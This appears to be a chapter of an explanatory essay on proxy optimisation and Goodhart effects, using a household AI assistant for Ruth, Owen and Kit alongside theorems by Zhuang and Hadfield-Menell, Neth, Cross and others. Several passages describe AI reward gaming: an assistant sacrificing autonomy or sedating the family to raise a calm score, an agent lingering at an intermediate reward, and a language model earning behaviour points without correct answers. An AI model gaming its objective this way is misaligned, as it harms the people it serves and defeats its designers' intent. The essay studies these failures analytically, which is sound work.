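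Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the same kind of budget to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and V is the sum of all four. Revenue is easy to measure and wellbeing extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the score. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below 0, the best state has 5 of each and a V of 20. Maximizing revenue plus engagement gives 7.07 of each, none of the other two, and a V of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's calculations, V rose at first and eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two attributes the score included.

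### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's stronger theorem shows when pursuing a proxy that measures only some of what matters can make things arbitrarily bad, rather than just worse. It depends on a mathematical property called compactness. A set of points in ordinary space is compact if it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction.

The theorem's condition is that, for every level of value *u*, however low, the set of states with a V of at least *u* and a cost C of at most 0 is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that either has a cost above 0 or is worse than *u*. If the condition holds, pursuing any subset proxy eventually takes V to *u* or below, provided that a left-out attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is some level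 *u*, some subset proxy and some route to its highest score along which V keeps returning to *u* or better.

The proof that compactness leads to harm extends the earlier argument. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest score in the set. If the lower bound leaves room to reduce a left-out attribute from that state, the freed resources can raise an attribute in the score. The resulting state is feasible but scores higher than any state in the set, so it lies outside the set and its value is below *u*. An assistant that moves toward the highest feasible score will eventually exceed the highest score in the set, and from then on V is below *u*.

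Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Compactness holds if attributes contribute separately to value and to cost, the extra cost per unit never drops below some positive minimum, and the extra value of each attribute relative to its extra cost never rises and shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The assistant keeps making trades that were worthwhile at first even after they become bad.

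The calm and autonomy example does not fit this theorem. C squares autonomy, so it has the same value at −3 as at 3 and does not increase everywhere. The website example has the same flaw. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives an example that does fit. A society cares about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, V is their sum, and feasible states satisfy 2*ˣ* + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20. Neither attribute can exceed about 4.32, so if the sum is at least *u*, neither can be lower than about *u* − 4.32. The set of feasible states whose sum is at least *u* is therefore bounded, and because it includes its boundary, it is compact.

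Suppose the score includes only happiness, and beauty cannot fall below 0. The assistant ends with happiness at about 4.25, beauty at 0, and V at about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −1, V would end at about 3.29, and if it could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.68. Happiness is nearly the same in all three cases because few resources are left to take from beauty, but each further drop in beauty still raises the score slightly.

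### Neth's two objections

Neth accepts the mathematics but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. He first objects that the theorem predicts harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and in practice they may not be. In the happiness and beauty example with lower bounds of 0, a society that starts at (3, 3) has a V of 6 and ends up worse off, at 4.25, while one that starts at (2, 2) has a V of 4 and ends up slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

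His other objection is that requiring compactness rules out every V that can't fall below some level. If *u* is lower than that level, the set of affordable states with a value of at least *u* contains every affordable state. When attributes have no lower bounds, they can fall without limit while the state stays affordable, so this set is not compact.

Neth illustrates this by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state as the old one did. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32), and pursuing happiness alone still leads to (4.25, 0). But compactness now fails, so the theorem no longer guarantees harm. It also doesn't guarantee harm to Ruth, Owen and Kit if the value of their weeks runs from 0 to 100.

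A theorem about unlimited losses needs some restriction of this kind, because nobody can lose without limit if V has a minimum. But most losses that would worry a family are limited. Neth adds that unbounded utilities cause their own problems in decisions under uncertainty, which is a reason not to base a theory of proxy failure on them.

Neth also gives a case in which compactness fails but the proxy still leads to the best feasible state. Feasible states satisfy *x* + *y* ≤ 5, V is *x* + 2*y*, and the score includes only *y*. A unit of *y* uses the same amount of resources as a unit of *x* but is worth twice as much. If neither can fall below 0, the assistant ends at (0, 5), which is the best feasible state even though *x* is at its lower bound, as the first theorem predicts. Compactness fails because *x* can fall forever while *y* rises half as fast, which keeps V constant and uses fewer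 and fewer resources.

### Two conditions about balance

Neth proposes two replacements for compactness, one for each standard against which someone might judge a loss.

Minimal Balance holds if every feasible state with the highest possible V has at least one left-out attribute above its lower bound. By the first theorem, pursuing the score drives all the left-out attributes to their lower bounds, so the assistant must end in a state worse than the best one, wherever it starts. The calm and autonomy example satisfies Minimal Balance because autonomy is 7.07 in the best state.

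Neth defends the condition by comparing attributes to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The score represents only some of them, and a fair agreement would probably not leave all the others with nothing. This is plausible for autonomy, but it can fail when increasing the left-out attribute uses much of the budget and the attribute matters little. Suppose feasible states satisfy 2^(*x* + 3) + 2*ʸ* ≤ 20, V is *x* + 2*y*, and neither attribute can fall below 0. The best state has *x* = 0, so maximizing a score that includes only *y* leads to that state, even though compactness holds.

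Actual Balance holds if some attribute the score leaves out starts above its lower bound, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the starting state. Pursuing the score ends with that attribute at its lower bound, so when the condition holds, the household ends up worse off than it began.

Actual Balance holds if the household starts at (6, 6), because it starts with a V of 12 and would have at most 10 with no autonomy. It fails if the household starts at (4, 4), because V is only 8 there and (10, 0) is better. In this example, the condition holds when the household starts with some autonomy and a V above 10. Neth thinks the condition is often realistic because the world is already fairly well-rounded, and existing arrangements usually have reasons behind them that people may not be able to measure. That seems right for a family that is doing reasonably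 well, but it is much less convincing for one in crisis, which is also the kind of family most likely to ask for help.

Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss but not necessary. Suppose a household has ten attributes, each at least 0, whose squares add up to at most 100. V is the sum of the attributes, and each starts at 2.9, so V starts at 29. If one attribute fell to 0 and the others adjusted as well as possible, V could reach 30, so no single attribute meets the condition. But an assistant that maximized only one attribute would drive the other nine to 0 and leave V at 10. When a score leaves out many things that each matter a little, a household may be able to tolerate losing any one of them but would be far worse off if it lost them all.

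Neth's conditions also require less of V. Rescaling V can change Compactness even when the ranking of states stays the same, as the example with values between 0 and 1 shows. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than the start, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. This is an important advantage when nobody can write the goal down. Ruth can often tell whether this month was better than last month, but she would struggle to say by how many points.

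### The price of using a proxy

Neth defines two kinds of proxy loss to measure the damage. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*\* the state with the highest score, assuming there is only one.

- Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible V minus V(*s*\*). It is positive under Minimal Balance.
- Actual proxy loss is V(*s*₀) − V(*s*\*). It is positive under Actual Balance.

| Start | V at the start | V at the end | Ideal proxy loss | Actual proxy loss |
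|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 6) | 12 | 10 | 4.14 | 2 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 10 | 4.14 | −2 |

A negative actual loss is a gain. Actual loss can never exceed ideal loss, because no starting state is better than the best one.

Ideal proxy loss also indicates how large a reduction in V is worth accepting to avoid the proxy. Suppose Ruth, Owen and Kit could find out how much autonomy each of them has and use that as well as calm to guide decisions, but doing so took many awkward conversations that reduced V by 3. That would be worth doing, since pursuing calm alone reduces V by 4.14. If the conversations reduced V by 5, the proxy would be the better choice. The calculation assumes that the assistant pursues calm to the end. If it stopped at (8, 6), the family would lose only 0.14, but someone would need to notice that V was about to fall. Calculating either loss requires numbers for V, so a family could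 use these losses to reason about a decision but could not read them off a dashboard.

### Speed, uncertainty and attributes that rise together

The theorems describe the eventual result of pursuing a score, but not how long it takes to get there. Suppose the assistant starts at (8, 6) and closes half the remaining gap between calm and 10 every month. V falls just below 12 in the third month. If the assistant closed half the gap every ten years instead, V would take thirty years to fall that far, and Kit would have left home long before then. Neth acknowledges that results about the short run would need further assumptions about the route taken.

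The route also determines whether there is a comfortable early phase. The calm and autonomy example has one only because the assistant uses up the wasted resources first. The assistant could instead go straight from (6, 6) to (7, 1), which raises calm by 1 and cuts V from 12 to 8. Both theorems and Actual Balance allow this.

The model also leaves out uncertainty. In the model, the assistant always reaches the state it aims for and causes everything that happens. Neth suggests treating each number in a state as an average over what might happen, in which case the results still hold. But averages don't show whether bad things happen together. A month in which calm and autonomy collapse in the same week can have the same averages as a month in which they collapse in different weeks, and the family may find one much harder to bear. People outside the assistant's control can also change the outcome.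 Kit may refuse to let it plan her afternoons, which would keep her autonomy above its lower bound whatever the score.

The most questionable assumption is that every attribute always uses up resources. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper remarked that its results depend heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. These assumptions exclude cases in which one good thing causes another. In many families, teenagers who make their own decisions argue less, so reducing their autonomy would also make the home less calm.

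If we add a rule to the example that calm can exceed autonomy by at most 4, an assistant that pursues calm alone has to protect autonomy too. It ends at about (8.78, 4.78), where V is 13.6, which is better than the 12 it started with at (6, 6). The proof fails at its first step because lowering autonomy at that point no longer frees anything the assistant can use to increase calm.

Autonomy is safe only if taking it away would make high calm harder to reach. It is not enough for autonomy and calm to be complementary. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks complementary if effort on one reduces the extra resources needed for effort on the other. Autonomy could reduce the resources needed for further calm in this way and still use more than it saves, in which case the assistant would drive autonomy to its lower bound.

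Correlation in past records gives even less protection. Neth points out that the first theorem requires only the score, not V, to be strictly increasing, so it also covers a score made entirely of things that nobody values for themselves. If Ruth and Owen want calm and use silence as a proxy because the two have usually gone together, the assistant will give up calm whenever that frees resources for more silence. The protection depends on whether the two stay linked under the actions available to the assistant. The rule linking calm to autonomy might hold while the assistant can only plan and persuade, but would fail once the assistant could add a sleep aid to the weekly shop.

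## When everything is counted but weighted wrongly

If the family's score included autonomy, the assistant would lose points for reducing it. But Ruth, Owen and Kit would still have to decide how many points of calm a point of autonomy is worth, and they could get that wrong. Wrong weights often do little harm, though some do almost as much harm as leaving an attribute out.

### A shopping budget

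*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, a series from the SatisfIA research project led by Jobst Heitzig, includes a model of an AI agent that shops for a household on a fixed budget. The model treats the household as a single person with consistent preferences, which is a large simplification.

Let *f*ⱼ be the share of the budget that goes to good *j*, and let *c*ⱼ be the weight of that good, meaning how much the household values it. The shares add up to 1, and so do the weights. Apart from a constant that depends on prices and the size of the budget, the true value of a shopping plan is

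V = Σ *c*ⱼ log *f*ⱼ

With the natural logarithm, each good has diminishing returns, since each doubling of its amount adds the same value. V also falls without limit as any share approaches 0, so the household needs at least a little of everything. We can derive the best shares in three steps.

1. Moving a tiny share ε of the budget from good *i* to good *j* changes V by about ε(*c*ⱼ/*f*ⱼ − *c*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ).
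2. If the ratio *c*/*f* differs between two goods, moving money towards the good with the higher ratio improves the plan. In the best plan, all the ratios are therefore equal.
3. Weights and shares both add up to 1, so the common ratio must be 1, and *f*ⱼ = *c*ⱼ.

The household should spend in proportion to its weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 for food, 0.3 for clothes and 0.2 for medicines. With £200 to spend, the best plan is £100 on food, £60 on clothes and £40 on medicines.

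The assistant has only estimates of the weights, *ĉ*ⱼ, and spends in proportion to those. The loss is the value of the best plan minus the value of the assistant's plan:

Σ *c*ⱼ log *c*ⱼ − Σ *c*ⱼ log *ĉ*ⱼ = Σ *c*ⱼ log(*c*ⱼ/*ĉ*ⱼ)

The expression on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true weights from the estimates. Statisticians use it to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. It applies here because weights that add up to 1 can be treated as probabilities. It is zero when the true and estimated weights are equal and positive otherwise.

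| Estimated weights | Food | Clothes | Medicines | Loss | Equivalent budget cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (correct) | £100 | £60 | £40 | 0 | none |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | £80 | £60 | £60 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.6, 0.39, 0.01 | £120 | £78 | £2 | 0.43 | 35% |

The last column expresses the loss as an equivalent budget cut. V depends on the budget through its logarithm, so a loss of *L* is as bad as cutting the budget by a fraction 1 − e^(−*L*).

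Misjudging food and medicines by 0.1 each lowers the family's wellbeing very little. In the bottom row, the estimates for food and clothes are wrong by similar amounts, and the extra food and clothes raise wellbeing by 0.17 in total. But leaving £2 for medicines reduces it by 0.60. Each further tenfold cut in the medicine money would reduce it by about another 0.46, without limit. At an estimate of exactly 0, the proxy no longer includes medicines and becomes a subset proxy.

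The opposite mistake causes a smaller loss. If medicines deserved 1% of the budget and the assistant gave them 20%, with the other weights swapped in the same way, the loss would be 0.18, equivalent to a 17% budget cut. In this model, a family that is unsure whether something matters does better to give it a moderate weight than almost none.

### Small errors that pay out every day

In the shopping model, money spent on any one good has diminishing returns, so a slightly wrong plan is only slightly worse than the best one. When the errors are small, halving all of them cuts the loss to about a quarter.

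Small errors in a proxy can do much more harm when the assistant acts over a long period. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent can reach a valuable goal only by passing through an intermediate one. Reaching the valuable goal earns a reward of *M*, after which the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state that earns little. If the proxy is correct except that it also gives *M*/20 for being at the intermediate goal, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by staying there forever.

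Something similar could happen with Ruth's nursing course. Suppose the score gives 100 points for passing an exam, which she can take once a year, and somebody adds 5 points for each day of revision because revision helps people pass. If Ruth can put off the exam indefinitely, the assistant scores highest by keeping her revising, which earns 5 points a day. Passing and then waiting a year for the next exam earns about 0.3 a day. The two rewards should have been compared by what each brings in over a year, rather than by 5 points looking small beside 100.

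### How good is the top-ranked plan?

A family that uses a wrong weight always risks choosing a plan that isn't the best, but it may have no better guide. The estimated scores are still useful if plans with higher scores are better on average.

The SatisfIA researchers tested this by simulation. They drew the true weights at random, multiplied each by a random error to get the assistant's estimates, and generated random plans for dividing the budget. They then ranked about 1,000 such plans by estimated value and by true value, and averaged the results over many sets of weights.

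With moderate errors, about a third of the estimates were off by a factor of more than 2.7. Average true value still rose with estimated rank all the way to the top. It was about −50 for the plan ranked 200th from the bottom and about −37 for the top-ranked plan. Taking the top-ranked plan was therefore best on average, although the household would rarely have chosen it.

The researchers then made the errors much larger, so that about a third of the estimates were off by a factor of more than 20. True value rose with estimated rank until about the 950th plan, then fell sharply among the top 50. Always choosing the plan at the 95th percentile beat always choosing the top one. This is probably because, when estimates are this bad, the top-ranked plans put nearly all the money into a few overvalued goods and leave almost nothing for something the household needs.

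The decline was stronger when there were few goods and when they were similar in true importance. The effect of the number of goods may be an artefact of the simulation. When there are many goods, a random plan is rarely close to the best for any set of weights, so the simulation may have contained no extreme plans to choose. An error factor of 20 is very large for groceries, but it would be less surprising for something like the value of Kit's privacy relative to an hour of her sleep.

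*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about training AI systems. A proxy that adds a constant to every true score is wrong about every state but ranks them all correctly, so selecting harder on it cannot make things worse on average. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found that as selection gets harder, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the behaviour that selection favours.

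### Learning from twenty ranked examples

Few families could state their weights as numbers. Ruth might find it easier to rank past weeks from best to worst and let the assistant work out what she values.

SatisfIA's other model tests this. A person cares about five quantities, each between −1 and 1, and true value is a complicated function of all five that falls to zero when any of them reaches an extreme. The person ranks 20 randomly chosen states, with small errors. The agent knows which quantities matter and the general form of the function, and looks for a simple version that fits the ranking. In each of 100 repetitions, the researchers used the fitted function to choose the best of 1,000 new states.

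The agent's favourite was truly among the best 100 in about a quarter of the runs, compared with 10% for a random choice. In about another quarter, it was among the worst 200, compared with 20% for a random choice. It was in the better half about half the time, as it would be by chance. Learning from the rankings made excellent choices more common, but also made terrible ones slightly more common.

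With only 100 runs, the difference between 25% and 20% could easily be luck. The task was also very hard, because the function had 1,024 unknown coefficients and the agent had 20 examples. Developers train reward models on far more comparisons, but an assistant new to a household might well start with about twenty.

### Setting the weights

Designers also get weights wrong in more ordinary ways. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a system for catching the mistakes language models make when they formulate optimisation problems, including wrong weights. A common cause is that the terms of a sum have different scales, so a term can be in the formula but have practically no effect on the decision.

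The family's score has this problem even though all three parts run from 0 to 100. Between the silent week and the sedated one, health changed by 2 points and calm by 9. If health readings hardly change from week to week and calm readings vary widely, calm will determine most of the assistant's choices, even though the family weighted the two equally.

Increasing the weight of a neglected part does not always help. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write formal descriptions of business processes and rewarded three kinds of quality. The researchers expected a kind to improve when it had three times the weight of each of the others. This didn't happen for Llama 3.1, the smaller model, and it worked only partly for Qwen, always with side effects on the other kinds. The researchers suggest that training pushed both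 models towards simpler outputs more strongly than the weights could push them in any other direction. A household assistant that plans rather than trains might not have this difficulty, but the experiment is a reason not to assume that tripling a part's weight will triple its influence.

### Any point on the frontier

A trade-off proxy rises with every attribute that matters but gives them the wrong relative weights. Cross and colleagues worked out how bad the outcome of pursuing such a proxy can be.

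In the attributes model, V and M are continuous and strictly increasing in the same attributes, and the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded. The frontier is the set of feasible combinations in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. A sufficiently powerful assistant with a trade-off proxy always moves towards the frontier, because anywhere else it could raise M by raising one attribute without lowering the others.

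The theorem describes where on the frontier optimisation can end up. For any level of value η below the best attainable, some trade-off proxy brings V to η or below in the limit of strong optimisation if and only if some point on the frontier has a value of η or less. A trade-off proxy can therefore lead to a result as bad as the frontier point that people like least.

To see the idea behind the proof, let *s*\* be the least-liked point on the frontier. Score each state by subtracting the amount of each attribute in *s*\* from the amount in that state, and taking the lowest difference. Then *s*\* scores 0. Any other feasible state has less of at least one attribute than *s*\*, because otherwise it would be an improvement on *s*\*, and *s*\* would not be on the frontier. So every other feasible state scores below 0, and *s*\* has the highest score. This score doesn't quite qualify, because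 it stays the same when an attribute other than the one with the lowest difference increases. Cross and colleagues construct a score that rises with every attribute and still has its only maximum at *s*\*.

The example of calm *x* and autonomy *y* shows how wrong the exchange rate has to be. As before, *x*² + *y*² can be at most 100, V is *x* + *y*, and the household starts at (6, 6) with a V of 12. This time the score includes autonomy but gives calm *w* times as much weight, so M = *wx* + *y*.

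| Weight on calm, *w* | Calm | Autonomy | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 2 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 5 | 9.81 | 1.96 | 11.77 |
| 10 | 9.95 | 1.00 | 10.95 |

The family ends up worse off than it started only if calm is given more than about 4.3 times its proper weight. Even at ten times, the family keeps some autonomy. Omitting autonomy is much worse because the family always ends at (10, 0), with no autonomy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes implies.

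But a score need not be a weighted sum. Consider M = *y* − 5√(10 − *x*), which also rises with both calm and autonomy. At (10, 0) it equals 0. Everywhere else within the limit, autonomy is less than 5√(10 − *x*), so the score is negative and the assistant moves to (10, 0), the worst part of the frontier. At the starting point, this score treats one unit of calm as worth 1.25 units of autonomy, which is close to the true rate of 1, so someone who checked the formula against ordinary weeks would find it reasonable. When calm reaches 9.9, however, the rate is almost 8.

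Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant where an agent buys the ingredients and prepares the meals. The agent cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but please customers less, so the best achievable combinations range from a few excellent meals to a great many bad ones. A score can rise with both meals and satisfaction and still be highest at the extreme with the most meals, where satisfaction has been given up entirely. The owners may have expected a compromise, since they told the agent to care about both.

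The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but not how often a designer would arrive at one. Cross and colleagues say that estimating this would require assumptions about which proxies are likely. The damage also depends on the shape of the frontier. In the calm and autonomy example, no trade-off proxy can lead to the worst state, (0, 0), because it is not on the frontier. A trade-off proxy can produce the worst feasible outcome only if some feasible combination cannot be compared with any other, meaning that every other combination is better than it on at least one attribute and worse on at least one other. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but unnatural.

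### One score for three people

So far the household has had a single V, but it has three members, and a formula that combines their scores trades one person off against another. Suppose one plan gives Ruth and Owen 90 each and Kit 30, for a mean of 70, while another gives all three 68. An assistant that maximises the mean will choose the first plan every week, leaving Kit at 30.

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root. It is 62.4 for the unequal plan and 68 for the equal one, which reverses the ranking. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the scores' logarithms, so this is the shopping formula again, with people in place of goods and equal weights. A 10% gain counts the same for everyone, so 3 points for Kit at 30 count as much as 9 points for Ruth at 90.

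Both formulas require comparisons between people. Neth points out that adding up different people's wellbeing assumes the problem of comparing it has been solved. Nobody can check whether Kit's 30 is as bad as a 30 from Owen would be. If Kit scores too harshly and those scores should be doubled, the two plans become 90, 90, 60 and 68, 68, 136, and the mean now favours the equal plan. Doubling Kit's scores can't change the ranking by geometric mean, because it multiplies both plans' geometric means by the same factor.

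The geometric mean depends instead on where each person's zero is. If Kit's zero describes a tolerable life and Owen's describes misery, so that all her scores should be 100 points higher, the geometric means become 101.7 and 91.9 and the unequal plan wins. A family that chooses this formula no longer has to agree on the size of a point, but it must agree on what zero means. The formula also gives Kit a lot of influence, since she can cut the household's score from 62.4 to 29 by answering 3 instead of 30.

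### The Human Development Index

Governments have argued about the same choice of formula on a larger scale. Since 1990, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number for each country. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* found that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 per year before 2020.

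The method rescales each of the three dimensions to run from 0 to 1. Life expectancy is measured on a scale from 20 to 85 years, so Benin's 60.8 years become (60.8 − 20)/(85 − 20), or 0.628. Benin scores 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. Until 2010 UNDP would have taken the ordinary mean of the three scores, 0.525. Since then it has taken the geometric mean, which UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give as 0.515. UNDP wanted a poor result in one dimension to show, and objected that the ordinary mean let a good result in another fully offset it. Within education, UNDP used a geometric mean of adults' years of schooling and children's expected years in 2010, but it now uses an ordinary mean because it wants countries whose adults had little schooling to get full credit for sending their children to school.

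Anand (2018) argues in *Recasting Human Development Measures* that switching the Human Development Index to a geometric mean was a mistake. A country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0 has an index of 0. If its health score rises to 0.8, the index is still 0, although UNDP had said that no dimension's changes should go unnoticed. Very low scores cause nearly the same problem. Zimbabwe's income in the 2010 report was barely above the minimum, which gave it an income score of about 0.01. Anand cites a calculation by the economist Martin Ravallion that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to reach the index of the next-lowest country.

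Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's index constant under the new formula if its people lived one year less. The amount was $0.51 per person a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwean incomes by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The implied value of a year of life was more than 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while income was 460 times higher. Anand thinks an extra year of life should count the same wherever a person lives, as it did under the old formula.

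Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the new index, replied that such trade-offs were not relevant to it. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this puzzling, because Rodríguez agreed that assuming constant trade-offs was a flaw in the old index. Rodríguez's reply may be reasonable for an index that only describes countries, but not for a score that an assistant maximises, because the assistant will carry out any exchange that the formula favours.

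Nobody has found a formula that settles how to weight the components. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Ravallion proposed an alternative with less extreme exchange rates between them. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that the alternative's exchange rates were more sensible but found that the HDI ranked countries more sensibly. He traced the HDI's flawed exchange rates and the alternative's flawed rankings to particular assumptions and showed how to build an index without those assumptions.

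### Back to the household

A geometric mean of health, calm and satisfaction would still rank Ruth, Owen and Kit's two bad weeks above the good one, because neither bad week has a low score on anything the family measures. The sedated week, with scores of 70, 97 and 90, has a geometric mean of 84.9, and the silent week has one of 83.5. The good week's scores total 226, so their ordinary mean is 75.3, and a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary one.

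Changing the form of a score can still help when the bad state scores poorly on one of the score's parts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a language model with a reward that added points for good behaviour to points for correct answers. The model learned to earn the behaviour points without being correct. Adjusting the weights shifted the problem without solving it, because a sum rewards each part regardless of the others. Changing the form of the reward fixed it. A family could similarly require a minimum score from each person.

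Any formula that combines each indicator across people first can't distinguish a household where one person does badly on everything from one where each person does badly on one thing. For example, Ruth, Owen and Kit might be scored on health, calm and satisfaction, with two 90s and one 30 on each indicator. The formula gives the same result whether Kit has all three 30s or Ruth has the 30 for health, Owen the 30 for calm and Kit the 30 for satisfaction. A geometric mean of all nine scores also comes to 62.4 in both cases, because the order of multiplication makes no difference.

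UNDP's inequality-adjusted index has this defect. It adjusts each dimension for inequality by reducing it by 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean, so scores of 90, 90 and 30 lead to a reduction of about 11%. UNDP says the index's main drawback is that it doesn't capture overlapping disadvantages, and that correcting this would require all the data on each person to come from a single survey. A household assistant already has such data. It could take the ordinary mean of each person's indicators first, then the geometric mean across people. The result is 62.4 when Kit has all the low scores and 70 when they are spread evenly across the family.

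Most statistics do not measure how money is shared within a household. UNDP measures income inequality with household income or consumption per head, so a family in which one person controls the money looks the same as one that shares it. The shopping model has the same gap, since £60 for clothes has the same value whether or not any of it is spent on Kit. In the late 1970s Britain replaced a tax allowance for children, which had mostly gone to fathers through their pay, with a cash benefit for mothers. Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported in 1997 that families then spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Other things changed too, but the timing suggests that what a family buys depends on who receives the money as well as how much there is.

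## Why choosing the highest score also selects for error

A score can include everything that matters, weighted correctly, and still mislead, because the assistant has to forecast how each possible timetable would turn out before Ruth, Owen and Kit live through the week. Choosing the highest forecast also selects for error (regressional Goodhart), so the winning forecast is probably too high.

### The optimiser's curse

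The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* compares it to an auction in which every bidder makes an unbiased guess at what an item is worth. The winner is usually someone who guessed too high.

The curse is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. In one of Arbital's examples, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $2. Five others lose $20 each, and the standard deviation of their errors is $100. One of the losing actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten.

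The simplest case has equal spreads. Measure both true value V and the forecast score M in points above an ordinary week, and let X = M − V be the error, so that a positive X means the forecast is too high. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Since V and X then play identical roles in the sum V + X, they have the same expected value once we know that the sum is *m*. Those two expected values must add up to *m*, so

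E[V | M = *m*] = *m*/2

If values and errors are equally spread out, a timetable with a forecast of 30 points will be worth 15 on average. More generally, the average fraction of the forecast that the family gets is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), where V is the value and X is the error. If the errors have twice the standard deviation of the values, that fraction is a fifth.

The family will be disappointed, but they should still choose the highest forecast, because a higher forecast always means a higher expected value. Halving every forecast would prevent the disappointment without changing the choice. In the dollar example, a correction would change the choice, because the unreliable estimates need to shrink much more than the reliable ones. But making that correction requires knowing how unreliable each estimate is, and Arbital points out that a wide search will also find any mistakes in those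 reliability figures.

### One bad forecast in a hundred

Suppose one forecast in a hundred is based on a bad reading. Owen leaves his watch in a drawer overnight, it records nine hours of stillness as perfect sleep, and the assistant extrapolates from that night to a whole timetable. Errors in these forecasts can go either way and are often around 100 points. Large errors follow a power law, so an error twice as large is only about eight times as rare. (The figures below use Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled by 100.) The other 99 are as before.

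| Timetables compared | Value of the winner with no faulty forecasts | Chance that a faulty forecast wins | Value of the winner with 1% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 4% | 10 |
| 100 | 18 | 31% | 12 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 97% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 27 | nearly 100% | under 1 |

The problem barely affects an assistant that compares ten timetables, but one that compares a thousand nearly always picks a timetable with a faulty forecast, and the family gets an almost ordinary week. Timetables with a forecast of 40 points are actually worth about 19 on average, while those with a forecast of 60 are worth only about 4.

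This is because a total of 60 can come from a value and an error of 30 each, or from an ordinary timetable with an error of 60. With normal errors, the first is far more likely, because normal distributions make one huge deviation much rarer than two moderate ones. With power-law errors, the second is more likely. The huge error could then belong to any timetable, and timetables are worth 0 on average.

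A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Power laws and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed; normal distributions are light-tailed. Heavy tails don't require a broken watch. If the assistant forecasts a benefit by multiplying several uncertain quantities, such as minutes saved, people affected and weeks the habit will last, the errors multiply too, and the result is roughly log-normal. (*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the term differently, for scores with an upper limit that bunch close to it.)

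### What the theorems establish

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) kept only the options in the top fraction α by score and studied how true value changes as α shrinks. They mostly assumed that value and error are independent.

- With normal value and error, expected value keeps rising. The correlation between score and value among the remaining options falls to zero, but extremely slowly.
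- If value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, expected value rises to a plateau and stays there. An exponential error that exceeds some level exceeds it by the same amount on average, whatever the level, so past a certain point extra selection finds only more error.
- If value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, expected value rises, drops sharply and returns to the average it had with no selection.

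In the power-law case, the correlation between score and worth turns negative. Suppose the density of the error falls as the fourth power of its size, and only scores of at least 3 qualify. Options worth 1 need an error of at least 2, and those that qualify have an average score of 4. Options worth 0 need an error of at least 3. Power-law errors exceed a higher minimum by more on average, so the options worth 0 that qualify have a higher average score, 4.5.

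From results like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that a correlation of 0.9 between score and value may not justify selecting anything narrower than about the top half. Safely selecting the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds are too pessimistic as a general rule. When value and error both have power-law tails, the heavier tail dominates, so the score is an excellent guide if error has the thinner tail. In one of their examples where error had the heavier tail, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million.

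Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about options whose score exceeds a threshold, again assuming that value V and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the expected value of these options approaches the average across all options as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and V has no upper limit, their expected value grows without limit as the threshold rises.

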